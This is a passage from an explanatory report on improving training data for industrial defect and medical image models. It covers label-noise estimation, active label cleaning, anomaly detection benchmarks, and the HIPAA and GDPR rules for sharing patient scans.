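3. For each image, find the classes whose probability reaches their threshold, and take the most probable if there are several. Count the images in a table of recorded label against suggested class.
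4. Treat images whose suggested class differs from their label as probable errors. Scale each row of the table up to the true number of images with that label to estimate how many errors there are in total.

Suppose a factory has 400 images labelled "sound" and 100 labelled "defective". The model gives the "sound" images an average probability of 90% for "sound", but the "defective" images only 70% for "defective", because it has seen fewer defects. Each average serves as the threshold for its class. An image labelled "sound" to which the model gives a 75% chance of being defective exceeds the 70% threshold and counts as a probable error. An image labelled "defective" that gets 85% for "sound" does not, because the threshold for "sound" is 90%. Flagging every disagreement between the model and the label would have flagged both. The thresholds thus prevent most of a rare class's labels from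 being flagged just because the model is unsure about that class.

If 300 of the 400 "sound" images reach some threshold and 20 of those 300 look defective, the method estimates that 27 of the 400 labels are wrong. If 80 of the 100 "defective" images reach some threshold and 5 of those 80 look sound, it estimates that 6 of the 100 labels are wrong. The estimated noise rate is then 33 in 500, or 6.6%.

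The estimate assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends on the class and not on the individual image. This assumption fails when inspectors disagree only about medium-length scratches. If all the inspectors use the same wrong cut-off, the model learns it too and does not flag the resulting errors. In a small dataset, an image may also look mislabelled only because the training data contained few similar images. With 20 pictures of a defect, for example, each model trains on about 16. An expert should therefore check the flagged images before anyone deletes or relabels them.

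### Active label cleaning

Confident learning does not specify how to allocate a limited number of expert readings. In *Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints*, Bernhardt, Castro and colleagues (2022) rank images to correct as many labels as possible per reading. They put obvious mistakes first because two new labels are usually enough to outvote them, while experts may need many readings to settle an ambiguous image.

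The score is the cross-entropy between the label and the model's prediction, minus the entropy of the prediction. For an image with one label, the cross-entropy is −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gives that label, so it is high when the label looks wrong. The entropy is highest when the model gives every label the same probability. If an image is labelled "sound" but the model gives a 95% probability that it is defective, the score is 2.996 − 0.199 = 2.797. At 60%, the score is 0.916 − 0.673 = 0.243, and at 5% it is −0.147.

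The procedure that Bernhardt and colleagues set out runs as follows:

1. Train a model on the noisy labels, preferably with a method that resists memorising them.
2. Score all the images and take the one with the highest score.
3. Collect new labels for it from different people until one answer has more votes than any other, counting the original label.
4. Set that image aside as cleaned and go on to the next, updating the model at intervals with the corrected labels.
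5. Stop when the budget of readings runs out.

They tested it on 26,684 chest X-rays from the NIH collection. A panel of radiologists had reviewed these images for a competition of the Radiological Society of North America, and the researchers treated the panel's labels as correct. They built a noisy set of labels mostly from the software labels that came with the collection. Where the software had found "consolidation" or "infiltration", which may or may not indicate pneumonia, they used the panel's label but flipped it in 10% of cases. About 12.6% of the resulting labels were wrong, but among the 6,012 X-rays with a pneumonia-like opacity, 2,056 (34%) were labelled as having none.

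An ordinary network trained on these labels reached 90% correct labels with a third of the readings that random selection needed. The researchers report that correcting labels this way was up to four times as efficient as random selection across their experiments.

Simple arithmetic makes a fourfold reduction in readings plausible. It takes two correct new readings to outvote a wrong label and one to confirm a correct label. At 12.6% noise, random selection turns up about seven correct labels for each wrong one, so it uses about nine readings per correction. A ranking that put every wrong label first would use two, about 4.5 times fewer. The possible reduction rises to about tenfold at 5% noise and shrinks as errors become more common.

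This explains most of a later, weaker result. Pal's *Improving Noisy Fine-Grained Datasets using Active Label Cleaning Framework* tested the method on photographs of 120 dog breeds and 200 bird species, with simulated labellers who confused similar breeds or species. The method needed only 1.2 to 1.5 times fewer readings than random selection. But 47% of the dog labels and 40% of the bird labels were wrong, and by the same arithmetic even a perfect ranking could have reduced readings only by a factor of about 1.6 and 1.75 respectively. The models were also a poor basis for ranking, since they identified only 27% to 34% of correctly labelled images.

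The X-ray result is limited because the relabelling was simulated. A program, rather than a radiologist, produced each new reading by drawing from probabilities based on the panel's earlier judgements. By the researchers' counts, about 1,250 of the 3,350 wrong labels were ones they had flipped at random, which are easier to spot than consistent mistakes. They acknowledge that a model can learn consistent errors and fail to flag them, and that a majority vote may be a poor standard when labellers differ in experience.

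They also left the entropy term out of the X-ray run because it made little difference, and suspected that this was because there were only two classes. The formula supports this, since with two classes and one label per image, subtracting the entropy doesn't change the order of the images on which the model disagrees with the label. The X-ray experiment therefore tested ranking by likely error. The entropy term, which penalizes difficulty, can matter only with more classes or more labels per image.

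Cleaner labels did improve models trained on everyday photographs. An ordinary network reached 73.6% accuracy with correct labels and 64.1% with 30% of them wrong. After the researchers relabelled about a third of the images, accuracy rose to between 68.4% and 70.9%, depending on which model chose the images to relabel.

Bernhardt and colleagues recommend cleaning the test labels before the training labels. With 40% of the labels wrong in both sets, one model scored 46.5% on the test set and another scored 45.9%, although their true accuracies were 65.8% and 69.9%. Relabelling 10% of the test images put the second model ahead by only 0.07 points, and relabelling 20% put it ahead by 0.6 points.

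Cleaning a test set this way can bias the evaluation. If the model being evaluated is used to select which labels experts review, they mostly correct the wrong labels that lower its score and leave those that match its predictions. The researchers advise selecting labels with a separate model that will not be evaluated or used afterwards, ideally one trained only on the test set.

### Cleaning with vision-language models

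Confident learning and active label cleaning both need a model trained on the noisy data. *Sanitizing Manufacturing Dataset Labels Using Vision-Language Models* (Mahjourian and Nguyen, 2025) instead uses CLIP, a pretrained model from OpenAI that converts pictures and phrases into lists of numbers, which are similar when a phrase describes a picture. The paper applies CLIP to Factorynet, a collection of 10,160 images with 6,426 different labels from human annotators and web pages.

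The method compares each image with its own labels and with every other label in the collection. This exposed useless labels such as "Lathe Information", misspellings such as "scithe", and an operator's control screen labelled "Ipad". A clustering program then groups labels with similar meanings and replaces each label with the most common one in its group, which reduced the 6,426 labels to 408.

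The grouping removed some distinctions. In the published examples, a safety helmet with earmuffs and a face shield, a bicycle helmet and a cap all became "helmet". That may be adequate for sorting pictures, but not for checking whether workers wear the right protection. The padlock group includes "Bicycle rear derailleur hangers", a part of a bicycle's gears. With slightly looser settings, the program put electronic locks, glass jars and a bell in one group, so a person still has to inspect the results.

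Mahjourian and Nguyen show examples of corrected labels but did not test whether training a model on them improved it. Their labels are also names of tools and machines, which are much more common in CLIP's web training data than a factory's rule that a scratch counts as a defect from 2.5 mm. The study is therefore weak evidence that a model like CLIP could clean defect labels.

### Letting healthcare experts edit the data

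Bhattacharya, Stumpf and Verbert (2025), in *Importance of User Control in Data-Centric Steering for Healthcare Experts*, compared manual corrections with automated ones. They recruited 74 doctors, nurses, paramedics and trainees online and gave each ten minutes to improve the training data of a diabetes model. Half could drop variables and set upper and lower limits for the rest. The other half could only review and accept a program's proposed corrections for problems such as outliers.

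In the manual group, 84% achieved higher accuracy than the original model, compared with 67% in the automated group. The manual group clicked more, but the two groups did not differ significantly in trust or understanding.

The study is only indirectly relevant to disagreement between experts, because its participants chose which records and variables to use, not which labels were right. They could also retrain as often as time allowed while aiming for the highest accuracy, which favours settings that score well by chance. Bhattacharya and colleagues warn of overfitting and human error, and suggest that groups of experts approve changes together. One participant wrote that with medical data, "Incorrect changes can be too risky." A limit on blood pressure or insulin that removes faulty readings may also remove data from very sick patients.

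### What happens when hard cases are discarded

Deleting doubtful cases is quicker than resolving them. Ng advises throwing out noisy examples, and Landing AI suggests automatically rejecting images on which labellers disagree. However, deletion loses training images near the cut-off and, more seriously, can raise measured accuracy while hiding or even causing dangerous errors.

If a factory deletes every test image of a scratch between 2 and 3 mm, a model with a cut-off of 3 mm gets a perfect score, although it misses a fifth of the real defects. Deleting the images makes the labels consistent, but the test no longer measures how the model handles the scratches that the inspectors disagreed about.

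Valeriano, Kohan Marzagão and colleagues (2025), in *Filtering instances and rejecting predictions to obtain reliable models in healthcare*, remove hard cases only from the training data. In use, their model declines to answer when its confidence is below a threshold and leaves those patients to a doctor. To find hard cases, they train seven algorithms and score each case as one minus the average probability the algorithms give to its recorded label. Both mislabelled patients and correctly labelled but unusual ones can score as hard.

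In one test, the model learned from 29,920 Brazilian dengue patients in 2023 and predicted which of 14,345 patients in early 2024 needed hospital care. With neither filtering nor rejection, it caught 85.5% of those who did. With both, the figure rose to 90.1%, but this counts only patients for whom the model gave an answer. The reported rates can be converted into outcomes for every 100 patients who needed hospital care:

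| Method | Caught by the model | Missed | Left to a doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 85.5 | 14.5 | 0 |
| Filter the hardest 10% | 86.0 | 14.0 | 0 |
| Reject below 94% confidence | 56.9 | 1.4 | 41.7 |
| Reject below 82% confidence | 76.0 | 7.2 | 16.8 |
| Filter 10% and reject below 94% | 81.2 | 8.9 | 9.9 |

Filtering alone barely changed the model's accuracy but made it more confident. At the same 94% threshold, the filtered model left far fewer patients to doctors, but it also missed about six times as many. Lowering the threshold to 82% without filtering led to slightly fewer misses than combining filtering with the 94% threshold, but left doctors about 30% of the patients who did not need hospital care, instead of 20%. Valeriano and colleagues prefer the combination as the best balance between accuracy and the number of answers the model gives. That may be true for an overloaded hospital,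 but most of the effect of filtering here resembles that of lowering the threshold.

A smaller test supports the objection more directly. The researchers trained a model on COVID-19 patients at one São Paulo hospital to predict which would become severely ill, then tested it on 185 patients at another. In one variant, they ranked training cases by their influence on the model's errors and removed 45% of them. The model then identified 32 of the 67 severe cases instead of 43, so sensitivity fell from 64.2% to 47.8%. But it correctly cleared 103 of the 118 other patients instead of 87, which raised overall accuracy from 70% to 73%. A team that looked only at accuracy would have chosen the model that missed 11 more severely ill patients.

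This was the worst result among several variants, and filtering with the seven algorithms did much less damage. Valeriano and colleagues suggest that the filter removed too many informative cases. They also warn that rare cases may be the valuable ones in healthcare, and that earlier studies reporting gains from filtering mostly measured overall accuracy.

### Keeping the disagreement as a graded label

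Developers can keep a disputed image, rather than delete it, and record how the experts voted. If one radiologist in three sees a pneumothorax, the label becomes 0.33 instead of "no". The usual training formula works unchanged with such labels and trains the model to predict 33% on similar images, whereas a majority vote would train it to predict zero.

The difference matters when a miss is much worse than a false alarm. If a hospital considers a miss 20 times worse, it should flag any patient whose risk exceeds 1 in 21, or about 5%. It would flag an X-ray with a predicted risk of 33% but not one with a predicted risk near zero, although both predictions could come from the same three opinions.

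Bernhardt and colleagues used graded probabilities of this kind for their simulated readers. They gave an X-ray a value of 0.66 if the panel had found an opacity with low confidence, and 0.33 if some readers had outlined one but the final label was negative. They used these values to simulate relabelling, not to train a diagnostic model. Valeriano and colleagues did not test graded labels either, so neither study directly compares grading with deletion, and the case for grading rests on the argument above.

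Grading also takes more expert time, because each image needs several readings. Three readings give only a rough estimate of how much radiologists disagree, since an image that divides them evenly still has a one-in-four chance that all three will agree. A team can reduce the number of readings by requesting extra ones only when the first two differ, but it will then miss some disputed images whose first two readings happen to match.

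Graded labels suit only some disagreements. When inspectors use different cut-offs, a label of 0.5 on a 2.6 mm scratch reflects a vague instruction, not uncertainty about the scratch. The factory should decide on a rule and relabel. If somebody pressed the wrong button, the label should be corrected. But when competent readers have the same instructions and still disagree about a shadow, their disagreement is information about the image, and a graded label preserves it until a biopsy or a later scan settles the question.

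A team can keep disputed images in the test set and report results on them separately from results on the images everyone agreed on. Among the 650 X-rays mentioned earlier, deleting the 6 uncertain cases of pneumothorax would leave only the 4 confirmed cases for measuring a miss rate.

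## How can a model learn defects or diseases it has rarely seen?

Careful labelling does little for a defect that has occurred only three times. Anomaly detection avoids the shortage by training a model on good parts, so that it can flag whatever departs from them. The foundry casts 10,000 impellers a day, so it can photograph thousands of good ones in a single shift. It also doesn't have to list every possible defect in advance. *From Benchmarks to Reality* (Heckler-Kram, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025), an account of an anomaly detection competition, points out that making such a list is hardly possible before production starts.

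### Learning from good parts only

Roth, Pemula and colleagues (2021) introduced PatchCore, one of the best-known methods, in *Towards Total Recall in Industrial Anomaly Detection*. PatchCore uses a network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled everyday photographs, without training it further.

1. Run each photograph of a good part through the network and take the outputs of its middle layers. For each small patch of the image, they form a list of numbers that describes the patch's texture and shape. The final layers are less useful because they blur fine detail and specialise in recognising everyday objects.
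2. Average each patch's numbers with those of its neighbours, so that small shifts in the part's position matter less.
3. Store the results for all good parts in a memory bank.
4. Thin out the bank by repeatedly picking the entry farthest from all those already picked, until, say, 1% of the entries have been kept.
5. For a new photograph, measure the distance from each patch to the nearest entry in the bank. The largest of these distances is the photograph's anomaly score, which PatchCore raises somewhat if the nearest entry is itself unusual.

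*Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (2026) describes a set-up in which each image has 784 patches, so 200 to 300 good images produce about 200,000 entries. Step 4 keeps rare but normal features, such as a serial number, that a random sample would probably drop. In Roth and colleagues' tests, keeping 1% of the entries cut the time per image from 0.6 to 0.17 seconds and barely changed accuracy.

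A single unusual patch is enough to raise the score, so the method can pick up small cracks. It is poorly suited to what Heckler-Kram and colleagues call logical anomalies, such as a bottle of orange juice with a cherry label, because every patch may look normal. It also has no built-in way to tell an acceptable flaw from a defect. If the factory tolerates scratches under 2.5 mm, the good photographs must include such scratches, and even then the score measures how unfamiliar a patch is, not how long the scratch is. Somebody still has to define which flaws are acceptable and apply that rule when choosing the good parts.

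A defect that slips into the photographs of good parts is worse, because similar defects then score close to zero. Chen (2026) reports that ordinary methods deteriorate significantly when the training images contain such defects. The amount of checking needed depends on how often the process produces defects. At one defect per 10,000 castings, 250 unchecked photographs have a 2.5% chance of containing one. On a new line where 2% of castings are defective, they would contain about five.

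### Where to set the alarm

The factory has to choose a threshold to turn scores into decisions. Suppose the scores of good castings average 10 with a standard deviation of 2, those of defective castings average 20 with a standard deviation of 4, and both follow a bell curve.

| Threshold | Good castings rejected per 10,000 | Defective castings missed per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1,587 | 2.3 |
| 14 | 228 | 6.7 |
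| 16 | 13 | 15.9 |
| 18 | 0.3 | 30.9 |

The AUC is 98.7% whichever row the factory picks. At the setting that leaves 13 castings a day to recheck, an inspector could easily keep up, but the system misses about one defect in six.

Most published results come from MVTec AD, a benchmark of 5,354 photographs of 15 products and materials, including bottles, screws and leather. All its training images show good parts. Its test images show 467 good parts and 1,258 defective ones, according to *MIAD* (2022). PatchCore reached an AUC of 99.1%, which rose to 99.6% when Roth and colleagues combined three larger networks and used larger images.

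At the threshold that gave the best F1 score, the 99.1% version made 19 false alarms (4.1% of good castings) and missed 23 defects (1.8%). At those rates, the foundry would reject about 400 good castings a day to look for one defective casting. The threshold with the best F1 score is low here because 73% of the test images show defects. The researchers also needed the test labels to find that threshold, which a factory with no pictures of defects cannot do.

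Such a factory can set the threshold from good parts alone. *SuperADD* (Roming, Lehnerer and colleagues, 2026), a successor to PatchCore, holds back an eighth of the good images and measures how far their patches lie from the memory bank. It sets the threshold at about 1.3 to 1.5 times the value that 95% of these distances fall below. This limits false alarms, but the miss rate remains unknown. In one of the paper's examples, a scratch on sheet metal showed clearly in the distances, but only part of it exceeded the threshold.

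### Why near-perfect scores on MVTec AD did not settle the problem

Heckler-Kram, Neudeck and colleagues (2025) reported in *The MVTec AD 2 Dataset* that the best methods often differed by less than one percentage point on older benchmarks such as MVTec AD, so they built a harder one. It has more than 8,000 images of eight products, including transparent and overlapping objects, good parts that vary a lot, and extremely small defects. Some test images have lighting that the training images lack. MVTec, the company that publishes both datasets, keeps the answers to the main test private.

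Roming and colleagues report these F1 scores on the private test:

| Product | PatchCore, familiar lighting | SuperADD, familiar lighting | SuperADD, mixed lighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabric | 11.5% | 88.5% | 86.1% |
| Rice | 3.8% | 73.8% | 74.3% |
| Wall plugs | 0.0% | 26.4% | 18.4% |
| Can | 0.3% | 11.6% | 0.4% |
| Mean of all eight | 3.7% | 57.4% | 54.4% |

PatchCore's scores of 99% and 4% are not directly comparable because they measure different things. The 99% is an AUC for whole images, which needs no threshold, while the 4% is a score for individual pixels after a threshold, which is a much stricter test. Suppose 0.5% of pixels are defective, and a detector finds 90% of them but wrongly flags 2% of the good ones. Only 18% of the flagged pixels are then defective, and F1 is 31%.

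But the new images are also harder. On AU-PRO, a measure of how well a method outlines defects, PatchCore scored about 93% on MVTec AD, whereas every method tested in the MVTec AD 2 paper averaged below 60% on the new dataset. The two papers may calculate AU-PRO slightly differently, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

SuperADD still stores patches of good parts and measures distances to them. Its main changes are a much larger pretrained network (DINOv3), overlapping crops of high-resolution images, and training images with randomly altered brightness. Its mean score was 57.4%, compared with 53.8% for the winner of the 2025 competition. It often missed thin scratches, a single hair in fruit jelly, and missing pieces. The results seem encouraging for fabric factories but not for can factories.

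Other recent benchmarks also suggest that the older ones were too easy. *ISP-AD*, a dataset of screen-printing defects collected partly on a factory floor, cites evidence that most public datasets favour ideal imaging conditions and so exaggerate how well methods would work in production.

Results were more mixed in a 2026 competition on semiconductor wafers, described in *ICME 2026 Grand Challenge on Cross-Scenario Defect Detection and Fine-Grained Severity Grading* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The test images came from unfamiliar production scenes, with new lighting, wafer textures and defect sizes. Two of the 14 ranked teams separated all 489 good images from all 1,834 defective ones, but their F1 scores for naming the type of defect were only 0.67 and 0.59. Nine teams scored below 0.7 even on telling good from defective. The organisers call false alarms under changed conditions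 the main bottleneck. Teams had 1,173 defective images to train on, far more than many factories could collect.

### A test on unfamiliar types of component

A company that remanufactures worn gearboxes to like-new condition has to inspect many kinds of part, including some its model was not trained on. Bauer, Geng and colleagues (2025) tested this situation in *A Dataset and Baseline for Deep Learning-Based Visual Quality Inspection in Remanufacturing*. They photographed 46 parts from a BMW and a Mini gearbox, cut the photographs into 15,588 patches and labelled each patch good or defective, using confident learning to find labels to recheck. The models were trained on both good and defective patches, so the task was ordinary classification rather than anomaly detection.

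When the researchers split the patches at random into training and test sets, every fully trained model scored an F1 above 96%. When they tested on a type of component absent from training, the average F1 fell to between 63% and 71%. Labelling every patch in the collection defective would score about 64% if defects are the positive class, although the proportion of defects differs between component types.

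One reason for the drop, the researchers suggest, is that a model could do well by recognising the part instead of the wear, because the patches from most individual parts were either nearly all good or nearly all defective. Random division rewards this shortcut by putting patches of the same gear in both sets. The researchers therefore added a term to the training formula that makes the network represent defective patches alike, and good patches alike, whatever component they come from. This raised one network's score on unfamiliar types from about 71% to 76%. Most of the improvement came from one type, the synchroniser body, and the network still did poorly on splines, the ridges that lock a part to its shaft.

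The data cover only 46 parts from two gearboxes, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other products. But both tests used the same labels and network designs, and only the division of the images changed. A team that had tried only the random division would have expected an F1 above 96% on a new component but got about 70%.

### What a pretrained model contributes

Pretraining reduces the number of local examples a model needs. A network trained on a very large number of photographs already responds to edges, textures and shapes, so the factory only has to establish which combinations of these are normal for its product. That probably helps explain why, on the cast impellers discussed earlier, adapted pretrained networks did so much better than BMW's small network trained from scratch. Pretraining does not remove the problem of unfamiliar parts, however, since all the networks in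 the gearbox study were pretrained.

The simplest approach is to keep the network's features fixed, as PatchCore does. With a single good image of each product, PatchCore had an average AUC of 84.1% on MVTec AD. This rose to 91.0% with five images, 93.8% with ten and 97.7% with fifty. Even one image is useful because it contributes hundreds of patches.

Fine-tuning continues the network's training on local examples. This can adapt the features to an unusual material, but it usually needs labelled defects, and the network can memorise a small dataset. On the random division of the gearbox images, networks with fixed DINOv2 features scored as low as 91.3%, while those that Bauer and colleagues trained fully scored more than 96%. One team in the wafer competition came fourth after fine-tuning a network for only about 30 minutes on two graphics processors. The winners fine-tuned two vision-language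 models, which process images and text, and added generated pictures of the rarest defects.

A user can also show a model a few reference images at the time of use, without further training. One track of the competition that Heckler-Kram and colleagues ran in 2025 allowed one to eight defect-free images per product and included logical anomalies. The winning entry scored an F1 of 92.9% with one image and 94.6% with eight. However, a random model scores 77.3%, because most of the test images show defects. The organisers also used the best possible threshold for each entry, which again requires the test answers.

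Gu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested a method of this kind on six industrial, logical and medical datasets. Its average AUC was 84.5% with one normal image, and adding one image of a defect raised it to 85.7%. The gain is small, but the defect image also lets a user show the model what counts as unacceptable.

The evidence for rare diseases is much weaker. *Multi-AD* (2026) and *Towards Continual Visual Anomaly Detection in the Medical Domain* (2025) apply the same methods to medical images, the latter using PatchCore. But healthy people differ from each other far more than castings from one mould do. A pacemaker or a healed fracture is unusual but is not the disease the doctor is looking for, so a high anomaly score is at most a reason to look at the image again.

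Gu and colleagues' average covers both medical and industrial images, so it is a poor guide to performance on any one disease. Peng and colleagues tested 18 language models on 5,000 samples of medical reasoning and found that specialist medical models did better at diagnosis, while general models did better at decision support and dialogue. A model can score well on such a test and still fail on uncommon diseases, because few of the samples involve them. Neither average gives the miss rate for a particular rare disease, which a hospital would need to know.

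### Do these models make local data work unnecessary?

By 2023, the standard approach was to train a separate detector for each product, using only good parts. In *A Survey of Recent Advances in Industrial Anomaly Detection*, Jiang, Hu and Zheng argue that models pretrained on web data have since undermined the assumption that each product needs its own detector. If one model works across products, a factory could buy it, show it a few good parts and skip the months of collecting and labelling defects. SuperADD already handles eight very different products with the same settings and no training. A single model for many products would also weaken Ng's economic argument for data-centric AI, which starts from the claim that nearly every factory needs its own system.

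Pretrained features may transfer poorly to images from unfamiliar sensors. Roth and colleagues acknowledge that PatchCore's performance depends on how well its pretrained features transfer to the new images, and everyday photographs have little in common with an ultrasound scan of a weld or an X-ray of the inside of a casting. This mismatch can matter even with ordinary cameras. Bauer and colleagues used colour photographs of gears, and they attributed the weaker results of fixed DINOv2 features to a difference between their images and the pretraining images.

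Even the strongest general models struggle with fine visual detail. *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 2,876 questions about images, each of which three people had answered correctly. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, solved 65.6% within three tries. It solved 83.4% of the questions that required telling similar things apart but only 27.5% of those that required counting, which would matter when checking that a part has all 12 of its holes. The researchers removed questions that models already answered easily, so these figures understate how well the models do on ordinary images.

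*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested how consistently 18 models answered 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but they averaged 85.8% when a group counted as correct only if the model answered all four variants correctly four times each. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, although only 58% of the questions came with an image. Extra reasoning helped much less on questions with images than on text.

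These results don't show that the models see worse than people. Individual people answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, less than the best models scored on the full set in a single try. The researchers also kept only questions that at least one earlier model had sometimes got wrong. The questions are about everyday scenes, not defects.

The pattern of errors is more relevant to inspection. If the best models had a 3% chance of error on every answer, they would get all 16 answers right in only 61% of groups. They did so in 85.8%, so their errors must be concentrated in certain tasks. A factory therefore can't rely on asking the model again and taking a majority vote. It has to find out whether the model keeps failing on the factory's own defect, which can't be inferred from a high average score on other images.

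Public benchmarks may also be unreliable tests of a model, because their images may have been part of its training data. Heckler-Kram and colleagues say that nobody can verify whether this happened with the benchmark in their few-example track. They recommend testing such models on private industrial images that are separate from the training data. A factory's own unpublished photographs are therefore valuable for testing, even if it no longer needs them for training.

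### How far the work moves from training to testing

The foundry would need 500 days to collect 100 training examples of one type of defect. A detector that learns from good parts avoids this wait, because the foundry can collect a few hundred photographs of good castings in less than an hour of production. The foundry can also estimate the false-alarm rate quickly by running the detector on a day's output and having inspectors recheck the castings it rejects.

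A foundry cannot estimate a model's miss rate without castings known to be defective. Collecting them for a test takes as long as collecting them for training, unless the foundry damages parts on purpose or uses artificial images. Similarly, a hospital may have plenty of normal scans, but it needs confirmed cases of a rare disease to learn how many a model misses.

Some work on training data also remains. The photographs of good products have to cover every lamp, supplier and acceptable mark, or the detector will raise false alarms on the ones that are missing. Experts still have to decide which scratches count as defects, and the factory has to repeat its tests when it adds a new component. Where ordinary cameras and pretrained features suit the product, anomaly detection can remove most of the need for defect examples in training, but testing still requires almost as many as before.

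## What does the law allow developers to collect, label and share?

The hospital described earlier takes 200 chest X-rays a day and stores 73,000 a year. A condition present in one in 10,000 scans would appear in only about seven of them, so a developer needs scans from many hospitals. Each hospital must have a lawful way to store, label and share the scans. US and EU law differ in what they let the developer receive, which also affects the checks the developer can later run on its model.

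### Removing identifiers under HIPAA

The main US law on patient data is the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA). Its privacy rule binds health insurers, most hospitals and doctors, and their "business associates" (companies that handle patient data for them). A hospital may store X-rays for treatment and have its radiologists label them to improve its own care. It may also pay an outside company to label them if the company signs a business associate contract. But if a developer wants the X-rays for its own research or product, the hospital generally has to get each patient's written authorisation, get a waiver from a research ethics board, or share a version of the data with fewer identifiers.

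HIPAA offers two ways to de-identify the scans. Both are in *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information* in the eCFR, the US government's online collection of federal regulations.

Under the safe harbor method, the hospital deletes 18 kinds of identifier, including names, phone numbers, record and insurance numbers, fingerprints, face photographs and any other unique code. It may keep only the year of each date and must group all ages of 90 or more together. It deletes every place smaller than a state, but may keep the first three digits of a ZIP code (the US postcode) if more than 20,000 people live in the area they cover. The hospital cannot use this method if it actually knows of a way to identify a patient from what is left. For an X-ray, it must remove identifiers from the file's header, the written report and any text printed on the picture.

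Under expert determination, a specialist in statistics or a similar field decides what to remove from the data. The expert must conclude that the risk of an expected recipient identifying a patient is "very small" and document the analysis. Guidance from HHS, the US health department, gives no numerical limit, because the risk depends on who receives the data and what other information they can find. Some experts certify the data only for a limited time, since new data sources and faster computers may make identification easier.

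HIPAA does not restrict the use of properly de-identified data, so the developer may train on the scans, publish them or sell them. The hospital can also attach a random code to each scan and keep the key. If a patient's X-ray was labelled "healthy" but a biopsy two years later finds a tumour, the hospital can look up the code and send the developer a corrected label.

HHS acknowledges that both methods leave some risk of re-identification, and an X-ray can itself help identify a patient. In *Deep learning-based patient re-identification*, Packhäuser and colleagues (2022) trained a network to detect whether two X-rays show the same person. It was right for about 96% of pairs from the public NIH collection. To name a patient this way, someone would still need another X-ray of the same patient with the name attached, which few people outside hospitals have.

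### What missing dates and places conceal

Suppose the hospital replaces its X-ray machine on 1 July, and a model's miss rate rises from 10% to 30% that day. A developer who has exact dates can see the jump and connect it with the new machine. If the shared data include only the year, the developer sees an average of about 20% and can't tell whether the change was sudden or gradual. Had the hospital replaced the machine on 1 December, the yearly average would be below 12%, and the developer might not notice any change.

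The list of 18 identifiers also includes device serial numbers. The rule covers identifiers of the patient and the patient's relatives, household members and employers, so it seems to apply to a pacemaker's serial number more than to that of the hospital's own X-ray machine. But a cautious hospital may delete both, and the developer then loses another way to find the cause.

Some hospitals shift all of a patient's dates by the same random number of days. The team behind the MIMIC collection, which includes the chest X-rays mentioned earlier, does this. A developer can still see that a tumour appeared 18 months after a scan, but can't reliably put different patients' scans in order.

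Removing patients' locations can hide unequal performance in the same way. Suppose 90% of the patients in a three-digit ZIP area live in a city, where the model misses 10% of cases, and the rest live in a mining town, where it misses 40%. Across the whole area, it misses 13%, which looks like slightly weak performance everywhere. In sparsely populated areas, the hospital has to replace the three digits with 000, which groups remote places that may have little in common. But sex and ethnic origin are not on the list, so a US developer can often compare miss rates between those groups.

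An expert can preserve more of the information these checks need. In an example from HHS, one dataset has detailed locations and five-year age bands, while another has rough locations and exact ages. The expert has to make sure that nobody can combine the two to identify a patient. A hospital could release one dataset with the month of each scan and another with each patient's town. The developer could use the first to check for shift and the second to check for local differences, but could not check whether the new machine harmed performance only in the mining town, because that requires the month and town for the same patient.

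### The limited data set

A hospital can avoid most of these losses by sharing a limited data set, which keeps full dates, towns and ZIP codes but not names, street addresses or record numbers. It is still protected health information, because the details it keeps can single people out. HHS cites estimates that date of birth, sex and five-digit ZIP code together single out more than half of US residents, compared with about 0.04%, or roughly 140,000 people, for year of birth, sex and three-digit ZIP code.

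| | Safe harbor | Expert determination | Limited data set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of scan | Year only | Expert decides | Full date |
| Patient's home | State and usually three ZIP digits | Expert decides | Town and full ZIP code |
| Permitted use | Any | Any | Research, public health and health care operations |
| Contract with recipient | Optional | Optional, unless the expert requires one | Compulsory |

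The contract, called a data use agreement, names who may use the data and for what, and bars the recipient from identifying or contacting patients. A company developing a product has to show that its work falls within one of the three permitted purposes, and it can't publish the data for others to test. The hospital must also share only the minimum necessary for the purpose. A limited data set is still the most useful of the three options for checking shift and unequal performance.

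### Health data under the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to any information about an identifiable person and has no list of identifiers to delete. It covers nearly anything someone does with that information, including storing, labelling or erasing a scan. Health data are special-category data, so a developer needs both a legal basis under Article 6 and an exception to Article 9's ban on processing such data.

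Explicit consent satisfies both articles, but the hospital would have to contact tens of thousands of patients for each year of scans. Those who reply may differ from those who don't, and anyone can withdraw consent later. Large collections therefore often rely on the exception for scientific research, which requires a basis in EU or national law and safeguards such as pseudonymisation. A public hospital can combine this exception with its public task under Article 6, and a company can combine it with a legitimate interest that outweighs the effect on patients. Other exceptions cover medical care and public health, including the safety of medical devices.

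National laws define these exceptions differently, and the GDPR lets countries add their own conditions for health data. A developer that wants scans from hospitals in three countries may need three legal analyses. An outside company can label the scans under a contract with the hospital, but may use them only as the hospital instructs.

### When coded scans count as anonymous

If the hospital replaces names with codes and keeps the key, the scans are pseudonymised. The GDPR applies to pseudonymised data but not to anonymous data, so a developer has much more freedom if its copy counts as anonymous. EU data protection authorities had tended to treat coded data as personal no matter who held it, because somebody still had the key.

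The Court of Justice of the EU rejected that as a general rule in *EDPS v SRB* on 4 September 2025. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), which deals with failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of the Spanish bank Banco Popular. It passed some of the comments, identified only by codes, to the consultancy Deloitte and kept the key. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees EU institutions, objected that the SRB had not told people that Deloitte might receive their data.

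The Court held that coded data are personal for a recipient only if that recipient has means of identifying the person that it could reasonably be expected to use. But whether the SRB had to inform people depended on whether the SRB itself could identify the writers when it collected their comments, which it could. A German drafting proposal in a working paper of the Council of the EU (2026) draws on the same case law. Under the proposal, coded data would not be personal for everyone merely because identifying information exists elsewhere.

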